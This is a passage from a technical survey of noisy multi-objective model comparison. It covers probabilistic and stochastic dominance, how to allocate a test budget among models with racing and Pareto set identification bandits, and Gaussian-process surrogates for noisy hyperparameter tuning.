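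a′ = a + (n − 1)/2 and b′ = b + (n − 1)S²/2

and estimate the variance as b′/(a′ − 1). With only three measurements per candidate, this estimate soon settled near the true value, while separate estimates for each candidate kept fluctuating. If the noise changes during the search, one can multiply the old a and b by a factor slightly below 1 before each update, so that older measurements gradually count for less.

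#### Single runs or averages

When the noise isn't normal, Fieldsend and Everson suggest comparing every measurement of A with every measurement of B and counting how often A is better on all objectives. This also works when noise is correlated across objectives, as long as each run's scores are kept together. However, the method estimates the chance that a single run of A beats a single run of B, which was 58% in the earlier example with gaps and noise of 1 point. More measurements would make that estimate more precise, but it would stay near 58%.

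For a claim about expected scores, one has to compare averages. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* does this in three steps:

1. For each candidate, draw as many scores as it has measurements, with replacement, and average them.
2. Repeat this 100 times to get a set of possible averages.
3. Count how often an average for A is better than an average for B on every objective.

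This estimate approaches 100% as evidence of true dominance accumulates. It is unreliable with very few measurements, because resampling two scores can produce only three different averages, and resampling three scores only ten. If all three of A's scores beat all three of B's on an objective, the bootstrap gives a 100% probability that A is better on that objective. If the models were equal, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

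The paper adjusts the bootstrap in two ways. It widens the spread of the resampled scores by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), where N is the number of measurements, because the bootstrap otherwise underestimates the variance. It also replaces one of the N draws with a deviation taken from other candidates. If a candidate has only one measurement, its noise estimate therefore comes entirely from other candidates, which assumes that its measurements are as noisy as theirs. The method was designed to guide re-evaluation during a search, where a rough probability is good enough.

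Multiplying separate probabilities gives the wrong result if noise is correlated across objectives. Khosravi, Raß and Teich (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that such correlation is common, because the same uncertain inputs often affect several objectives. They compare each objective separately against a threshold and then apply the ordinary definition of dominance. This avoids the multiplication, but the developer must still decide how to treat an objective with no clear winner. Counting it as a tie brings back the problem with Phan and Suzuki's rule.

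### Choosing a threshold

A dominance rule needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough. The next table continues the screening example, with noise of 1 point, true gaps of 1 point and four measurements of each model. The rule deletes a model if the probability that its rival is better exceeds the threshold on both objectives.

| Threshold on each objective | Truly dominated model deleted | One of two good models deleted |
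|---|---|---|
| 50% (compare averages) | 85% | 14.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 3% | below 0.01% |

A threshold of 80% prevents most wrong deletions but leaves about half of the dominated models on the frontier, and a threshold of 95% leaves most of them. Keeping both kinds of error rare requires more measurements. With 16 measurements of each model, a 95% threshold removes the dominated model 78% of the time.

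Karshenas, Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in *Interval-based ranking in noisy evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, study a rule that represents each noisy score as an interval. When lower scores are better, candidate A dominates candidate B if the share of A's interval that lies below all of B's reaches a chosen threshold on every noisy objective. They prove that raising the threshold never removes a candidate from the frontier. Raising the confidence level of the intervals also never removes one, provided that the dominating candidate has the better average on every noisy objective.

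However, their rule can favor a model because its score is noisier. Suppose A's interval runs from 0 to 10 and B's from 4 to 6, so both have an average of 5. Then 40% of A's interval lies below B's, while none of B's lies below A's. With a threshold of 30%, A would beat B on this objective just because A's score is less certain.

A very strict rule can also ruin a search. Phan and Suzuki tested one that declares dominance only if the middle halves of the two candidates' scores are separate on every objective. With normally distributed noise, the search ended with almost none of the true frontier's hypervolume on all ten problems. Such a rule probably leaves too many candidates undominated for selection to favour the good ones. More measurements would not help much, because the middle half reflects the spread of individual scores, which does not shrink as the average becomes more precise.

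#### Different thresholds for entry and deletion

Fieldsend and Everson use one threshold for adding a candidate to the frontier and another for removing a current member. They add up the probabilities that each current member dominates the candidate. At 90% confidence, a candidate enters only if this sum is below 0.1, and a current member leaves only if its own sum reaches 0.9.

This protects current members but makes it harder for newcomers to join the frontier. With two objectives, a newcomer whose measured scores match a member's has a 25% probability of being dominated by that member, so the rule rejects the newcomer. The sum also grows with the size of the frontier. If each of 18 rivals has a 5% chance of dominating a member, the sum reaches 0.9 and the rule deletes the member, although no single rival is likely to dominate it. Fieldsend and Everson mention using only the largest probability,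 but this could keep a member that many rivals each have a high probability of dominating, as long as every probability is below the threshold.

Another option is to change the threshold over time. In *A Confidence-based Dominance Operator in Evolutionary Algorithms for Noisy Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, Boonma and Suzuki propose keeping the confidence level between 90% and 99% and raising it as the candidates converge. But their published formula lowers the level as the candidates converge, so their good results are weak evidence for the schedule they describe.

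### Average scores and whole distributions

All the claims so far concern expected scores, but a better average can hide a serious risk. Suppose recipe A always produces a model with 80% accuracy, while recipe B produces one with 85% accuracy nine times out of ten and one with 45% otherwise. B has the higher average, 81%, but someone who will train only once and cannot check the result may prefer A. Comparing medians would favor B even more, by 85% to 80%. *Pareto-dominance in noisy environments* (2009) therefore combines the median with a measure of the scores' spread.

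Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of scores. On a single objective where higher is better, A stochastically dominates B if A is at least as likely as B to exceed any given score. Equivalently, A gives at least as much expected utility as B to anyone who never prefers a lower score. Neither recipe in the example dominates the other in this sense, because A is more likely to exceed 79% and B is more likely to exceed 84%.

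With two or more objectives, these definitions are no longer equivalent. van der Laag, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Center-Outward q-Dominance*, explain the two versions:

- A weakly dominates B if, for any set of limits with one limit per objective, A is no more likely than B to score at or below all of them at once.
- A strongly dominates B if every user whose satisfaction never falls when a score rises expects at least as much satisfaction from A as from B.

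Strong dominance implies weak dominance, but weak dominance does not imply strong dominance. A counterexample from earlier work has only two possible outcomes per candidate. Suppose a score of 1 means a trained model meets a target and 0 means it does not. Recipe X always meets exactly one of two targets, with an equal chance of meeting either. Recipe Y meets both targets half the time and neither the other half.

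Recipe X weakly dominates recipe Y because X never misses both targets, while Y misses both half the time, and X and Y are equally likely to fall at or below all other limits. But X does not strongly dominate Y, because only Y can give a user a model that meets both targets. Each recipe meets each target half the time, so testing one objective at a time cannot distinguish them.

Strong dominance also implies that A's expected score is at least as good on every objective, so it is a stricter requirement than dominance between averages. It makes sense when each user gets the result of a single training run, as with the junk-mail filter in the opening section.

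#### Center-outward q-dominance

Strong dominance is hard to test directly because it involves every possible user. Van der Laag and colleagues instead match each candidate's scores to a shared set of reference points. With two objectives, these points form rings inside a disc. Each score gets one point, and the matching minimizes the total squared distance between scores and points. Typical scores get points near the centre, and extreme ones get points near the edge.

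The method then compares the two models' scores matched to each reference point. A q-dominates B if A's score is at least as good as B's on every objective at every point within distance q of the centre, where the edge is at distance 1. Because the points are spread evenly over the rings, q is also the share of the distribution that the comparison covers. If A q-dominates B for every q below 1, then A strongly dominates B.

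If dominance is shown only up to the 0.9 quantile, the most extreme tenth of each distribution remains unchecked. That tenth may include the collapsed runs, which are the reason for comparing whole distributions.

Because the reference points are shared, each candidate has to be matched only once. An earlier method by Rioux and colleagues matches every ordered pair separately, so 20 candidates require 380 matchings instead of 20.

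#### How many scores q-dominance needs

The paper proves that if A truly q-dominates B at every level and there are enough measured scores, the scores will show this dominance with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the theorem assumes that the dominance is real, δ limits the risk of missing it. The paper calls δ the Type I error, which normally means the risk of a false claim, but the theorem does not limit how often the method declares dominance that does not exist.

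The required number of scores also depends on the smallest gap between matched scores and on how smooth the distributions are, and a developer knows neither. With two objectives and as many rings as points per ring, halving a small gap multiplies the theorem's requirement by 256, while a test of averages would need only four times as many scores. The theorem gives a sufficient number, so fewer scores may work in practice, but it is little help in planning an experiment.

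#### Results on seven tuning methods

To test the method, van der Laag and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of seven hyperparameter tuners, including random search and random search with four times the budget. Each tuner had run 30 times on each of 25 problems with two to four objectives. They took at most five candidates from each run's final frontier, which gave up to 150 scores per tuner on each problem, and ranked the tuners by q-dominance.

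Ranking the tuners by q-dominance gave a different order from ranking them by average hypervolume. MIES, an evolutionary tuner, had the best average rank under q-dominance, and every tuner except EHVI was significantly better than random search. Under hypervolume, ParEGO came first, and MIES was not significantly better than random search. But q-dominance showed no significant differences among the six tuners other than plain random search.

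On one problem, MIES and ParEGO had almost the same average hypervolume score, 0.0400 and 0.0399, but q-dominance ranked MIES clearly higher. MIES produced more very good results but also some worse ones. If the worse results reflect a real risk, MIES does not strongly dominate ParEGO, and a cautious user could reasonably prefer ParEGO. MIES can still rank higher because q-dominance also counts dominance that holds for only part of the distribution.

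The analysis excluded six of the 25 problems because each had one solution far better than all others. Only MIES found that solution in five of the six, so the exclusion probably worked against MIES. The theorem also requires independent scores, but these were not fully independent because up to five came from the same run.

In a second experiment, NSGA-II used q-dominance to select candidates on five standard test problems with noisy inputs. On four of them, it converged faster than versions that used averages or single measurements. Both q-dominance and averaging used 64 measurements per candidate. That is feasible when the test function is quick to compute, but few developers can train every configuration 64 times.

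## Dividing a test budget among a fixed list of models

A developer who can run only a few dozen measurements can divide them unequally, because some models need many more repeats than others before it is clear whether they belong on the frontier. In this section the list of models is fixed, unlike in a search that also creates new ones, so the developer only has to decide which models to measure again.

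Suppose three models screen patients, and every measurement has noise of 1 percentage point on each error rate:

| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6% |
| B | 6% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 10% |

A and B truly trade off. Both dominate C, by at least 4 points on each objective.

The number of measurements needed to separate two models grows with σ²/δ², the noise variance divided by the squared gap, as in the earlier seed-count formula. If the gap must be twice the standard error of the difference between the averages, separating A from B takes eight measurements of each. The gap between C and its rivals is four times as large, so separating C takes a sixteenth as many measurements, which is less than one.

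| Measurements of A, B and C | Total | False dominance between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 4.4% |
| 11, 11, 2 | 24 | 1.9% |
| 11, 11, 11 | 33 | 1.9% |

C has almost no chance of reaching the observed frontier in any of these rows, so nine of its measurements in the last row are wasted. The waste grows with the number of weak models. With 18 models like C instead of one, equal allocation would take 220 measurements to reduce the error to 1.9%, while measuring each weak model twice and A and B 11 times each would take 58.

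Since the true gaps are unknown, the methods below first measure every model a little, then adjust the allocation as results come in. Some are designed to make errors as rare as possible within a fixed budget. Others work with a fixed confidence level. The developer sets an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and testing continues until the method can meet that rate.

### Ranking and selection

Engineers often compare designs, such as airline schedules, by running a random simulation of each one many times. Ranking and selection is the study of how to divide those runs. Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, proposed a method for several objectives called MOCBA:

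1. Run every design a few times.
2. For each design, add up the probabilities that each of the others dominates it, using the formula for normally distributed noise from the previous section. The *K* designs with the lowest sums form the provisional frontier.
3. For each design, estimate how far the sums on the provisional frontier would fall if that design got a few more runs. The estimate leaves the design's average unchanged and reduces only its uncertainty.
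4. Give the next runs to the design or designs that would produce the largest fall, then return to step 2. Stop when every sum on the provisional frontier is below a chosen limit, or when the budget runs out.

Lee and colleagues tested this on five designs with three objectives. Using the true averages, they calculated that equal allocation needed 550 runs to reach their limit and that the best fixed allocation needed 400. MOCBA took 297 on average over 20 trials. They suggest that it beat the best fixed allocation because it uses earlier results at each step. But MOCBA stops according to measured scores, so a few lucky scores can end a trial too soon. The trials took from 39 to 638 runs, and some of the saving may come from stopping early. In a fairer test with 25 designs, where equal allocation also stopped according to measured scores, MOCBA still took only about half as many runs.

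MOCBA does not guarantee a correct frontier. It assumes normal noise and independent objectives, and this version also assumes that the developer knows *K*, the number of designs on the true frontier, which nobody choosing among trained models knows. Knowing *K* also makes the problem easier, because there is no need to show that the remaining designs are dominated. A 2010 version by the same group bases the allocation on the probabilities of false inclusion and false exclusion. Feldman and Hunter's allocation allows for correlated objectives, but they prove it optimal only as the budget grows very large.

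Branke and Zhang's method, M-MOBA, is simpler and "myopic", meaning that it looks only one step ahead. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes this approach as giving each new measurement to the model whose result is most likely to change the observed frontier. After *n* measurements with an estimated noise of σ̂, one more measurement shifts a model's average by a random amount that follows Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by σ̂/√(n(n + 1)).

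With four measurements and an estimated noise of 1 point, the scale is 0.22 points. One more measurement then has a 14% chance of changing the frontier if that takes a shift of 0.3 points, and a 0.02% chance if it takes a shift of 4 points. M-MOBA also assumes normal noise and independent objectives, and it offers no guarantee either. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can allocate measurements poorly late in the process, when no single measurement is likely to change the frontier but ten more of the same model might.

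Even when the frontier is identified correctly, a user can pick the wrong model from it because the measured scores are inaccurate. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, calls this "error by selection". One variant of M-MOBA addresses it by measuring the model whose next score is expected to change the frontier's hypervolume most. It tests models less when their position hardly matters.

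### Racing

Racing methods measure all surviving candidates in rounds and drop the weaker ones after each round if the evidence is strong enough. F-Race, which was built for a single objective, scores every survivor on the same test problem or data split in each round and ranks them. If four candidates are equally good, each should have an average rank of about 2.5. Friedman's test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, F-Race drops the candidates that rank significantly worse than the leader. Because F-Race uses only ranks within a round, it does not assume normally distributed noise, and a data split that is equally hard for all candidates does not distort the comparison.

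S-Race extends the idea to several objectives. For each pair of models, A and B, it counts the rounds in which A dominates B and those in which B dominates A, and ignores the rest. A sign test then checks whether the counts are too uneven to be due to chance. If A dominated B in five rounds and B never dominated A, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, or about 3%.

S-Race counts dominance between single measurements, which can differ from dominance in expected scores. Suppose model A is better than model B by 3 points on false positives but worse by 0.2 points on false negatives, with noise of 1 point. Neither model dominates the other in expected scores, yet A dominates B in 44% of rounds and B dominates A in only 1%. S-Race will therefore eventually delete B, and extra rounds make this more certain. That may be acceptable if 0.2 points is too little to matter, but a developer who cares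 about small differences has to compare averages instead.

Racing also tests the candidates after every round, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If two candidates are equally good and the developer runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten rounds, at least one test will be significant about 19% of the time. Neither F-Race nor S-Race guarantees a limit on the overall error rate. Later racing methods use sequential tests, whose error limits account for repeated testing.

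### Pareto set identification

Bandit theory studies how to divide trials among options whose average payoffs are unknown. In this field, finding the frontier is called Pareto set identification, and the methods for it have proven bounds on how often they fail.

Auer and colleagues gave a fixed-confidence algorithm in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2016). The algorithm measures all undecided models equally often and computes a confidence interval for each score. It rejects a model when the intervals show that another model dominates it, and accepts a model when they show that it is on the frontier and dominates no model still undecided. With the chosen confidence, the result contains every model on the true frontier. It may also contain dominated models that fall short by less than a tolerance set by the developer.

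The cost depends on a gap Δᵢ for each model, and the number of measurements is roughly proportional to

Σᵢ σ²/Δᵢ²

A dominated model's gap is the largest margin by which any rival dominates it. A frontier model's gap is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the smallest change that would make it dominate, or be dominated by, another frontier model. The second measures how hard it is to classify the dominated models around it. This matters because if only one frontier model dominates some weak model, the algorithm has to keep measuring that frontier model until it can reject the weak one. In the three-model example, the gaps are 1 point for A, 1 point for B and 4 points for C, so C adds only 1/16 to the sum of inverse squared gaps, which is about 2.06.

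*Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) replaces the equal rounds with an algorithm that chooses which model to measure at each step. It finds the undecided model that could most plausibly be on the frontier and the rival most likely to dominate it, then measures whichever has been measured less. Its confidence intervals hold for all steps simultaneously, so repeated checking doesn't raise the error rate. On random problems with five options and yes-or-no outcomes, the algorithm used 20 to 25% fewer measurements than the accept-and-reject algorithm.

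Both algorithms needed many measurements. With two objectives and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the newer one took about 151,000 on average to find the whole frontier, but only 811 to find one model on it. A developer who needs only one or two good options can therefore save most of the budget. Another relaxation lets the algorithm leave out frontier models that are nearly as good as one it has already accepted. This cut the number of measurements by up to 86%, while the result still contained over 90% of the frontier.

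#### Elimination with a fixed budget

A developer usually knows the budget in advance. For that case, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, developed empirical-gap elimination:

1. Measure every undecided model the same number of times and average the results with all earlier measurements of that model.
2. Estimate each model's gap from the averages.
3. Take out the model with the largest estimated gap, because it is the easiest to classify. If it is on the observed frontier, accept it. Otherwise reject it.
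4. Repeat with the remaining models, which now get more measurements each.

One version removes one model per round, and another removes half of the remaining models. When a frontier model and a dominated one tie for the largest gap, the algorithm removes the dominated one. If the algorithm removed the dominated model's only dominator first, the dominated model would appear to belong on the frontier.

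The probability of any error falls exponentially with the total budget *T*. If the gaps are sorted from smallest to largest, the bound on this probability for *K* models shrinks roughly like

exp(−T / (σ² · H₂ · log K)), where H₂ = maxᵢ i/Δ₍ᵢ₎²

For equal allocation, K/Δ₍₁₎² replaces H₂ · log K, as if every model were as hard to classify as the hardest one. The proof assumes independent measurements and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but it allows the objectives to be correlated.

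The constants in the full bound make it useless for planning small experiments. In the three-model example, the bound guarantees an error rate below 5% only after about 2,500 measurements, although the 24 well-placed measurements in the earlier table brought the error to about 2%. The evidence that the method works at realistic budgets comes from experiments. Kone and colleagues ran it 4,000 times on each of several problems, including 20 vaccination strategies with three immune responses and 206 hardware designs with two objectives. Both versions made far fewer errors than equal allocation, and neither was clearly better. A rival method worked well when it was given the problem's difficulty, but failed badly when it had to estimate the difficulty during the run.

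*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses the same gaps to choose among prompts, and *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) adapts the elimination rule to candidates whose scores share a linear model. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Bandits* (Crepon, 2024) gives an algorithm for the fixed-confidence setting that needs the fewest measurements possible when the allowed error rate is very small.

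Elimination stops testing a model early if it is obviously on the frontier, so the model's final scores rest on few measurements. The error guarantee does not cover this side effect, and someone choosing from the frontier is then exposed to Branke's error by selection. It makes sense to save part of the budget for measuring the finalists again.

### Finding the frontier from human votes

Many language-model rankings come from arenas, where a user sees two anonymous answers to a prompt and votes for the better one. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren adapt empirical-gap elimination to such votes. At each step, their algorithm, VB-EGE, chooses two models and an objective on which to compare them, such as code or mathematics.

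#### Borda scores

A vote gives no score for either model, so VB-EGE has to construct one. It assumes that each model *i* has a hidden strength θᵢ on each objective, and that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A model's Borda score on an objective is its average probability of beating each of the other models. Three models with strengths of 1, 0 and −1 have Borda scores of 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19.

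A stronger model always has a higher Borda score, so the frontier of Borda scores is the same as the frontier of hidden strengths. Borda scores are also easy to estimate. The algorithm pairs a model with a random opponent, records a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and averages the results. It always draws opponents from the full list, including models it has already classified. If it drew only from the unclassified models, the opponents would get tougher and the score would no longer measure the same thing.

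Other voting models would also preserve the order, as long as a greater advantage in strength always means a higher chance of winning. The order could change if voters tended to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

#### Phased elimination

VB-EGE calculates each model's gap from its Borda scores, using Kone and colleagues' definition. The algorithm acts on a gap only if it exceeds a threshold, which halves each phase (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) while the number of comparisons per model and objective roughly quadruples. Within a phase, the algorithm accepts or rejects the model with the largest gap, removes it from the undecided models, recalculates the remaining gaps from the same data, and repeats until no gap exceeds the threshold. Then it collects more votes on the undecided models only.

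If the developer allows an error rate of δ, the algorithm stops and returns the correct frontier with probability at least 1 − δ. For *d* objectives, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to d · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ², apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how far apart the strengths are. Shan and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee could do much better in the worst case.

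The guarantee holds only if every gap is above zero. If two models are exactly tied in a way that affects the frontier, the algorithm may never stop, so a developer needs to cap the number of votes. The algorithm also uses a stricter definition of dominance, under which a model leaves the frontier only if a rival is better on every objective.

#### Savings on Arena data

Shan and colleagues tested VB-EGE on votes from three public datasets, with an allowed error rate of 5%:

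| Dataset | Models | Objectives | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-140K | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Search-Arena-24K | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| VisionArena-Battle | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Three methods that sample uniformly served as baselines for VB-EGE. The most similar one, a version of VB-EGE that never stops measuring a model early, needed 4.0 to 16.5 times as many votes as VB-EGE. A method that estimates the hidden strengths directly needed 1.2 to 18.3 times as many, and a simpler Borda method needed 15 to 301 times as many. On artificial data where all the dominated models were equally hard to classify, stopping early saved almost no votes.

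Every method found the right frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset. The allowed error rate was 5%, which suggests the thresholds are stricter than they need to be. The "right" frontier here means the one calculated from the logged votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether that frontier matches the models' true one. The results exclude ties and votes that rated both answers as bad.

The savings are relative, and the total number of comparisons can still be large. For Arena-140K, the published formulas require about 1,500 comparisons per model and objective before a gap of 0.25 counts. Doing this for all 35 models would take about 263,000 votes, but the dataset has only 73,135 usable ones. The experiment could use more votes than that because it sampled the logged votes with replacement.

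VB-EGE deals only with evaluation noise, because each model's weights stay the same from vote to vote. It can therefore compare trained models but not training recipes, however many votes it collects.

### When each measurement is a training run

When a developer compares training recipes, each measurement requires a new training run, so the budget is perhaps twenty runs rather than thousands of votes. The σ²/δ² rule still applies, but that is too few runs for the formal guarantees. Estimating σ separately for each configuration would use up most of the runs, so the developer has to pool the estimate across configurations or take it from earlier experiments.

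With so few runs, dropping configurations early is risky. One cautious plan is to train every configuration once and set aside only those that another beats on every noisy objective by at least about 2.8σ, the threshold from the earlier section on measuring noise. The remaining runs go to the configurations that are still close.

Each run also has to be scored, and the developer must decide how many test items to use. Let σ_t be the training noise, σ_e the standard deviation of the result on a single item, and c_run and c_item the costs of training a run and scoring one item. For a given amount of money, the most precise average comes from scoring each run on

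n = (σ_e/σ_t) · √(c_run/c_item)

items. Suppose a run costs $200, an item costs 1 cent, the error rate is 6% and the training noise is 1 point. Then σ_e is about 24 points and *n* is about 3,400. With far fewer items, evaluation noise spoils expensive runs. With far more, the money would do more good in another run.

Configurations can also differ in cost. If a run of B costs four times as much as a run of A and both are equally noisy, a fixed budget gives the most precise comparison when it buys twice as many runs of A as of B.

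A method that chooses one measurement after another also leaves hardware idle if each result takes days. Kone and colleagues face the same delay in clinical trials and plan a batched version of their algorithm. Elimination in rounds suits training better, because the developer can train all the surviving configurations in parallel.

#### Discarding after partial training

To save compute, many tuning methods stop weak configurations before training ends. Karl and colleagues include them among multi-fidelity methods, which use cheap approximations to divide an expensive budget better. Stopping early is different from scoring a finished model on fewer items. The score on a random subset of items is noisy, but on average it equals the score on the full test. The score after a tenth of training may differ from the final score even on average:

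partial score = final expected score + bias + noise

A bias shared by all configurations would leave their order unchanged, but configurations learn at different speeds. For example, one with a low learning rate may start slowly and finish ahead.

| Configuration | Cost per 1,000 requests | Expected error after a tenth of training | Expected final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cents | 12% | 8% |
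| B | 10 cents | 10% | 9% |

When fully trained, A is more accurate and B is cheaper, so neither dominates the other. After a tenth of training, however, B is ahead on both objectives. With noise of 1 point, a developer who trains each configuration once to that stage will see B dominate A 92% of the time. Repeating the short runs four times reduces the noise but raises this to 99.8%, which makes the developer more confident in a conclusion that is false for the finished models.

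Before relying on early stopping, a developer can train a few varied configurations to the end and check whether their early ranking matches their final ranking. These should include some that looked weak early on, because a check limited to the early leaders would miss any slow starter that would have overtaken them.

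## Smoothing noisy scores with a surrogate model

Most of the allocation methods in the previous section treat each model's scores as unrelated to every other model's, but similar configurations tend to perform similarly. If learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both give error rates around 7%, an error rate of 5% at 0.002 is probably partly due to luck. A surrogate model can therefore use runs of similar configurations as a partial substitute for repeat runs.

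### How a surrogate borrows information

The most common surrogate in this field is the Gaussian process. It treats the true scores of all configurations as jointly normally distributed, with a covariance that shrinks as two configurations become less alike. A function called the kernel turns the difference between their settings into that covariance. For a configuration *x*, the predicted score and its variance are

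prediction(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where *y* lists the measured scores and *m* is the score expected before any runs. *K* holds the covariances between the true scores of the measured configurations, and k(x) holds their covariances with *x*. The noise variance σ² appears only on the diagonal, because the formula assumes that noise affects each run separately.

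Suppose a developer tries six of ten evenly spaced learning rates once each. Before any runs, the developer expects error rates around 6%, with true error rates varying by 1 percentage point. The noise is also 1 point. The true error rates of neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.8, which falls to 0.41 for settings two steps apart and almost to zero for settings five steps apart.

| Setting | Measured error | After simple shrinkage | Surrogate's prediction |
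|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 5.75% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 5.5% | 5.75% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.75% | 5.7% |

Setting 2 has the best measured score, and simple shrinkage toward the average leaves it in first place. The surrogate moves it behind settings 8, 9 and 10 because both of its neighbours scored badly. The surrogate's prediction for setting 2 gives 32% of the weight to its own score, 23% to each neighbour's score and the rest to the prior average, which is 6%.

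Including the neighbours also reduces the standard deviation of setting 2's true error from 0.71 points, based on its own run alone, to 0.56. One extra run of setting 2 would have achieved about the same reduction.

With several objectives, developers usually fit a separate surrogate to each noisy one. Exact objectives such as parameter count need none.

### Interpolation, the nugget and re-interpolation

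If σ² is zero, the prediction at every measured setting equals the measured score, with no uncertainty. This exact interpolation suits a deterministic computer simulation but leaves lucky scores uncorrected. In the example, an interpolating surrogate would keep setting 2 at 5.0% and predict about 5.6% for an untried learning rate halfway to setting 3. It would also predict more than 9% for setting 4, although no measured error is above 7%, because a smooth curve must swing widely to pass through all three noisy points. With the noise term, both predictions are between 6% and 6.5%.

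Statisticians call the term added to the diagonal the nugget. *NOSTRA* (Ghasemzadeh and van Beek, 2025) adds it to the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix, as R + δ²I, so its nugget δ² is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true scores. In the example, δ² is 1. Some software adds a tiny nugget just to keep the matrix easy to invert, so a tool that uses a nugget may still not account for realistic noise.

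Karl and colleagues list re-interpolation as another way to handle noise. It fits a noisy regression, then replaces each measured score with its prediction and interpolates exactly through those predictions. The predictions stay the same everywhere, but the uncertainty at every measured configuration becomes zero, so the model predicts no benefit from evaluating a configuration again. This suits a simulation that always returns the same result, but a second training run does provide new information.

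### Giving each configuration its own noise level

Stochastic kriging, which Ankenman, Nelson and Staum proposed in 2010, allows the noise to differ between configurations. Kriging is an older name for Gaussian-process regression. The model for run *r* of configuration *xᵢ* is

score = m(xᵢ) + M(xᵢ) + εᵣ(xᵢ)

where *m* is the overall trend, *M* is a smooth random deviation from it, and ε is the noise of that run. The developer averages the runs of each configuration. If configuration *i* has noise variance σᵢ² and *rᵢ* independent runs, its entry on the diagonal is σᵢ²/rᵢ instead of σ².

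The next table changes only the measurement at setting 2 in the example, leaving its average score at 5.0%.

| Measurement at setting 2 | Weight on its own score | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, noise of 1 point | 32% | 6.1% |
| One run, noise of 2 points | 10% | 6.5% |
| Four runs, noise of 1 point | 65% | 5.6% |

After four runs that average 5.0%, setting 2 ties with setting 9. The surrogate therefore stops discounting an unusual score once enough runs support it.

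The developer has to estimate every σᵢ², and these estimates are unreliable with only a few runs of each configuration. Ghasemzadeh and van Beek assume equal noise everywhere because a model with unequal noise needs more data. A compromise is to pool the estimates within groups of configurations that are likely to be similarly noisy, such as those that share a training method.

### Choosing the next run

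To choose the next run, Bayesian optimization scores each untried configuration with an acquisition function, which rewards both a good prediction and high uncertainty, and trains the one with the highest value. A common choice for a single objective is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new configuration would beat the incumbent, counting a worse result as zero. If lower scores are better, the incumbent's score is z and the prediction is ẑ with standard deviation s, it equals

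(z − ẑ) · Φ((z − ẑ)/s) + s · φ((z − ẑ)/s)

This calculation is distorted when the best measured score owes something to luck. For example, a configuration with a prediction of 5.6% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points has an expected improvement of 0.10 points if the target is the measured 5.0% at setting 2, but 0.32 points if the target is the best prediction, 5.6% at setting 9. When the target is too hard to beat, the rule also favours very uncertain configurations over ones with good predictions.

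Morales-Hernández, Van Nieuwenhuyse and Nápoles (2022), in *Multi-objective hyperparameter optimization with performance uncertainty*, combine expected improvement with unequal noise for several objectives. After scoring an initial set of configurations, their method, GP_MOTPE, repeats these steps:

1. It draws random weights and combines the objectives into one score, which is mainly the largest of the weighted objectives. It fits stochastic kriging to that score, using repeated measurements to estimate each configuration's noise.
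2. It sorts the configurations by dominance and labels the best 30% "good". For each hyperparameter, it estimates how often each value occurs among the good configurations and among the rest.
3. It draws 1,000 candidates from the good values and keeps those that look more like the good group than the other one.
4. Among these, it trains the candidate with the highest expected improvement. The target is the predicted score of the configuration with the best measured average, so a lucky average sets a less extreme target.

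The second step still sorts by measured averages, so false dominance can put a lucky configuration in the good group.

On three artificial problems, with noise from 1% to 50% of each objective's range, GP_MOTPE beat a search that used only the surrogate. On one of these problems, a search that used only the good and poor groups, without a surrogate, beat both. The three methods then tuned three types of classifier on 12 datasets to reduce error and raise recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. Their results did not differ significantly (p = 0.565). GP_MOTPE had the best average rank on validation data (1.89, against 1.99 and 2.13), but the method without a surrogate had the best average rank on test data (1.88, against 1.97 and 2.15).

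These experiments provide little evidence about whether modelling unequal noise helps, because they did not include a surrogate that assumed equal noise. The noise estimates for the classifiers came from ten-fold cross-validation, whose folds are not independent repeats.

### Improvement over an uncertain frontier

Random weights are one way to handle several objectives. Another is to value a candidate by how much it would enlarge the hypervolume. The hypervolume improvement of a candidate with scores *y* over a frontier *P* is

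HVI(y | P) = HV(P ∪ {y}) − HV(P)

Since nobody knows *y* before the run, expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) averages this over the surrogate's predictions.

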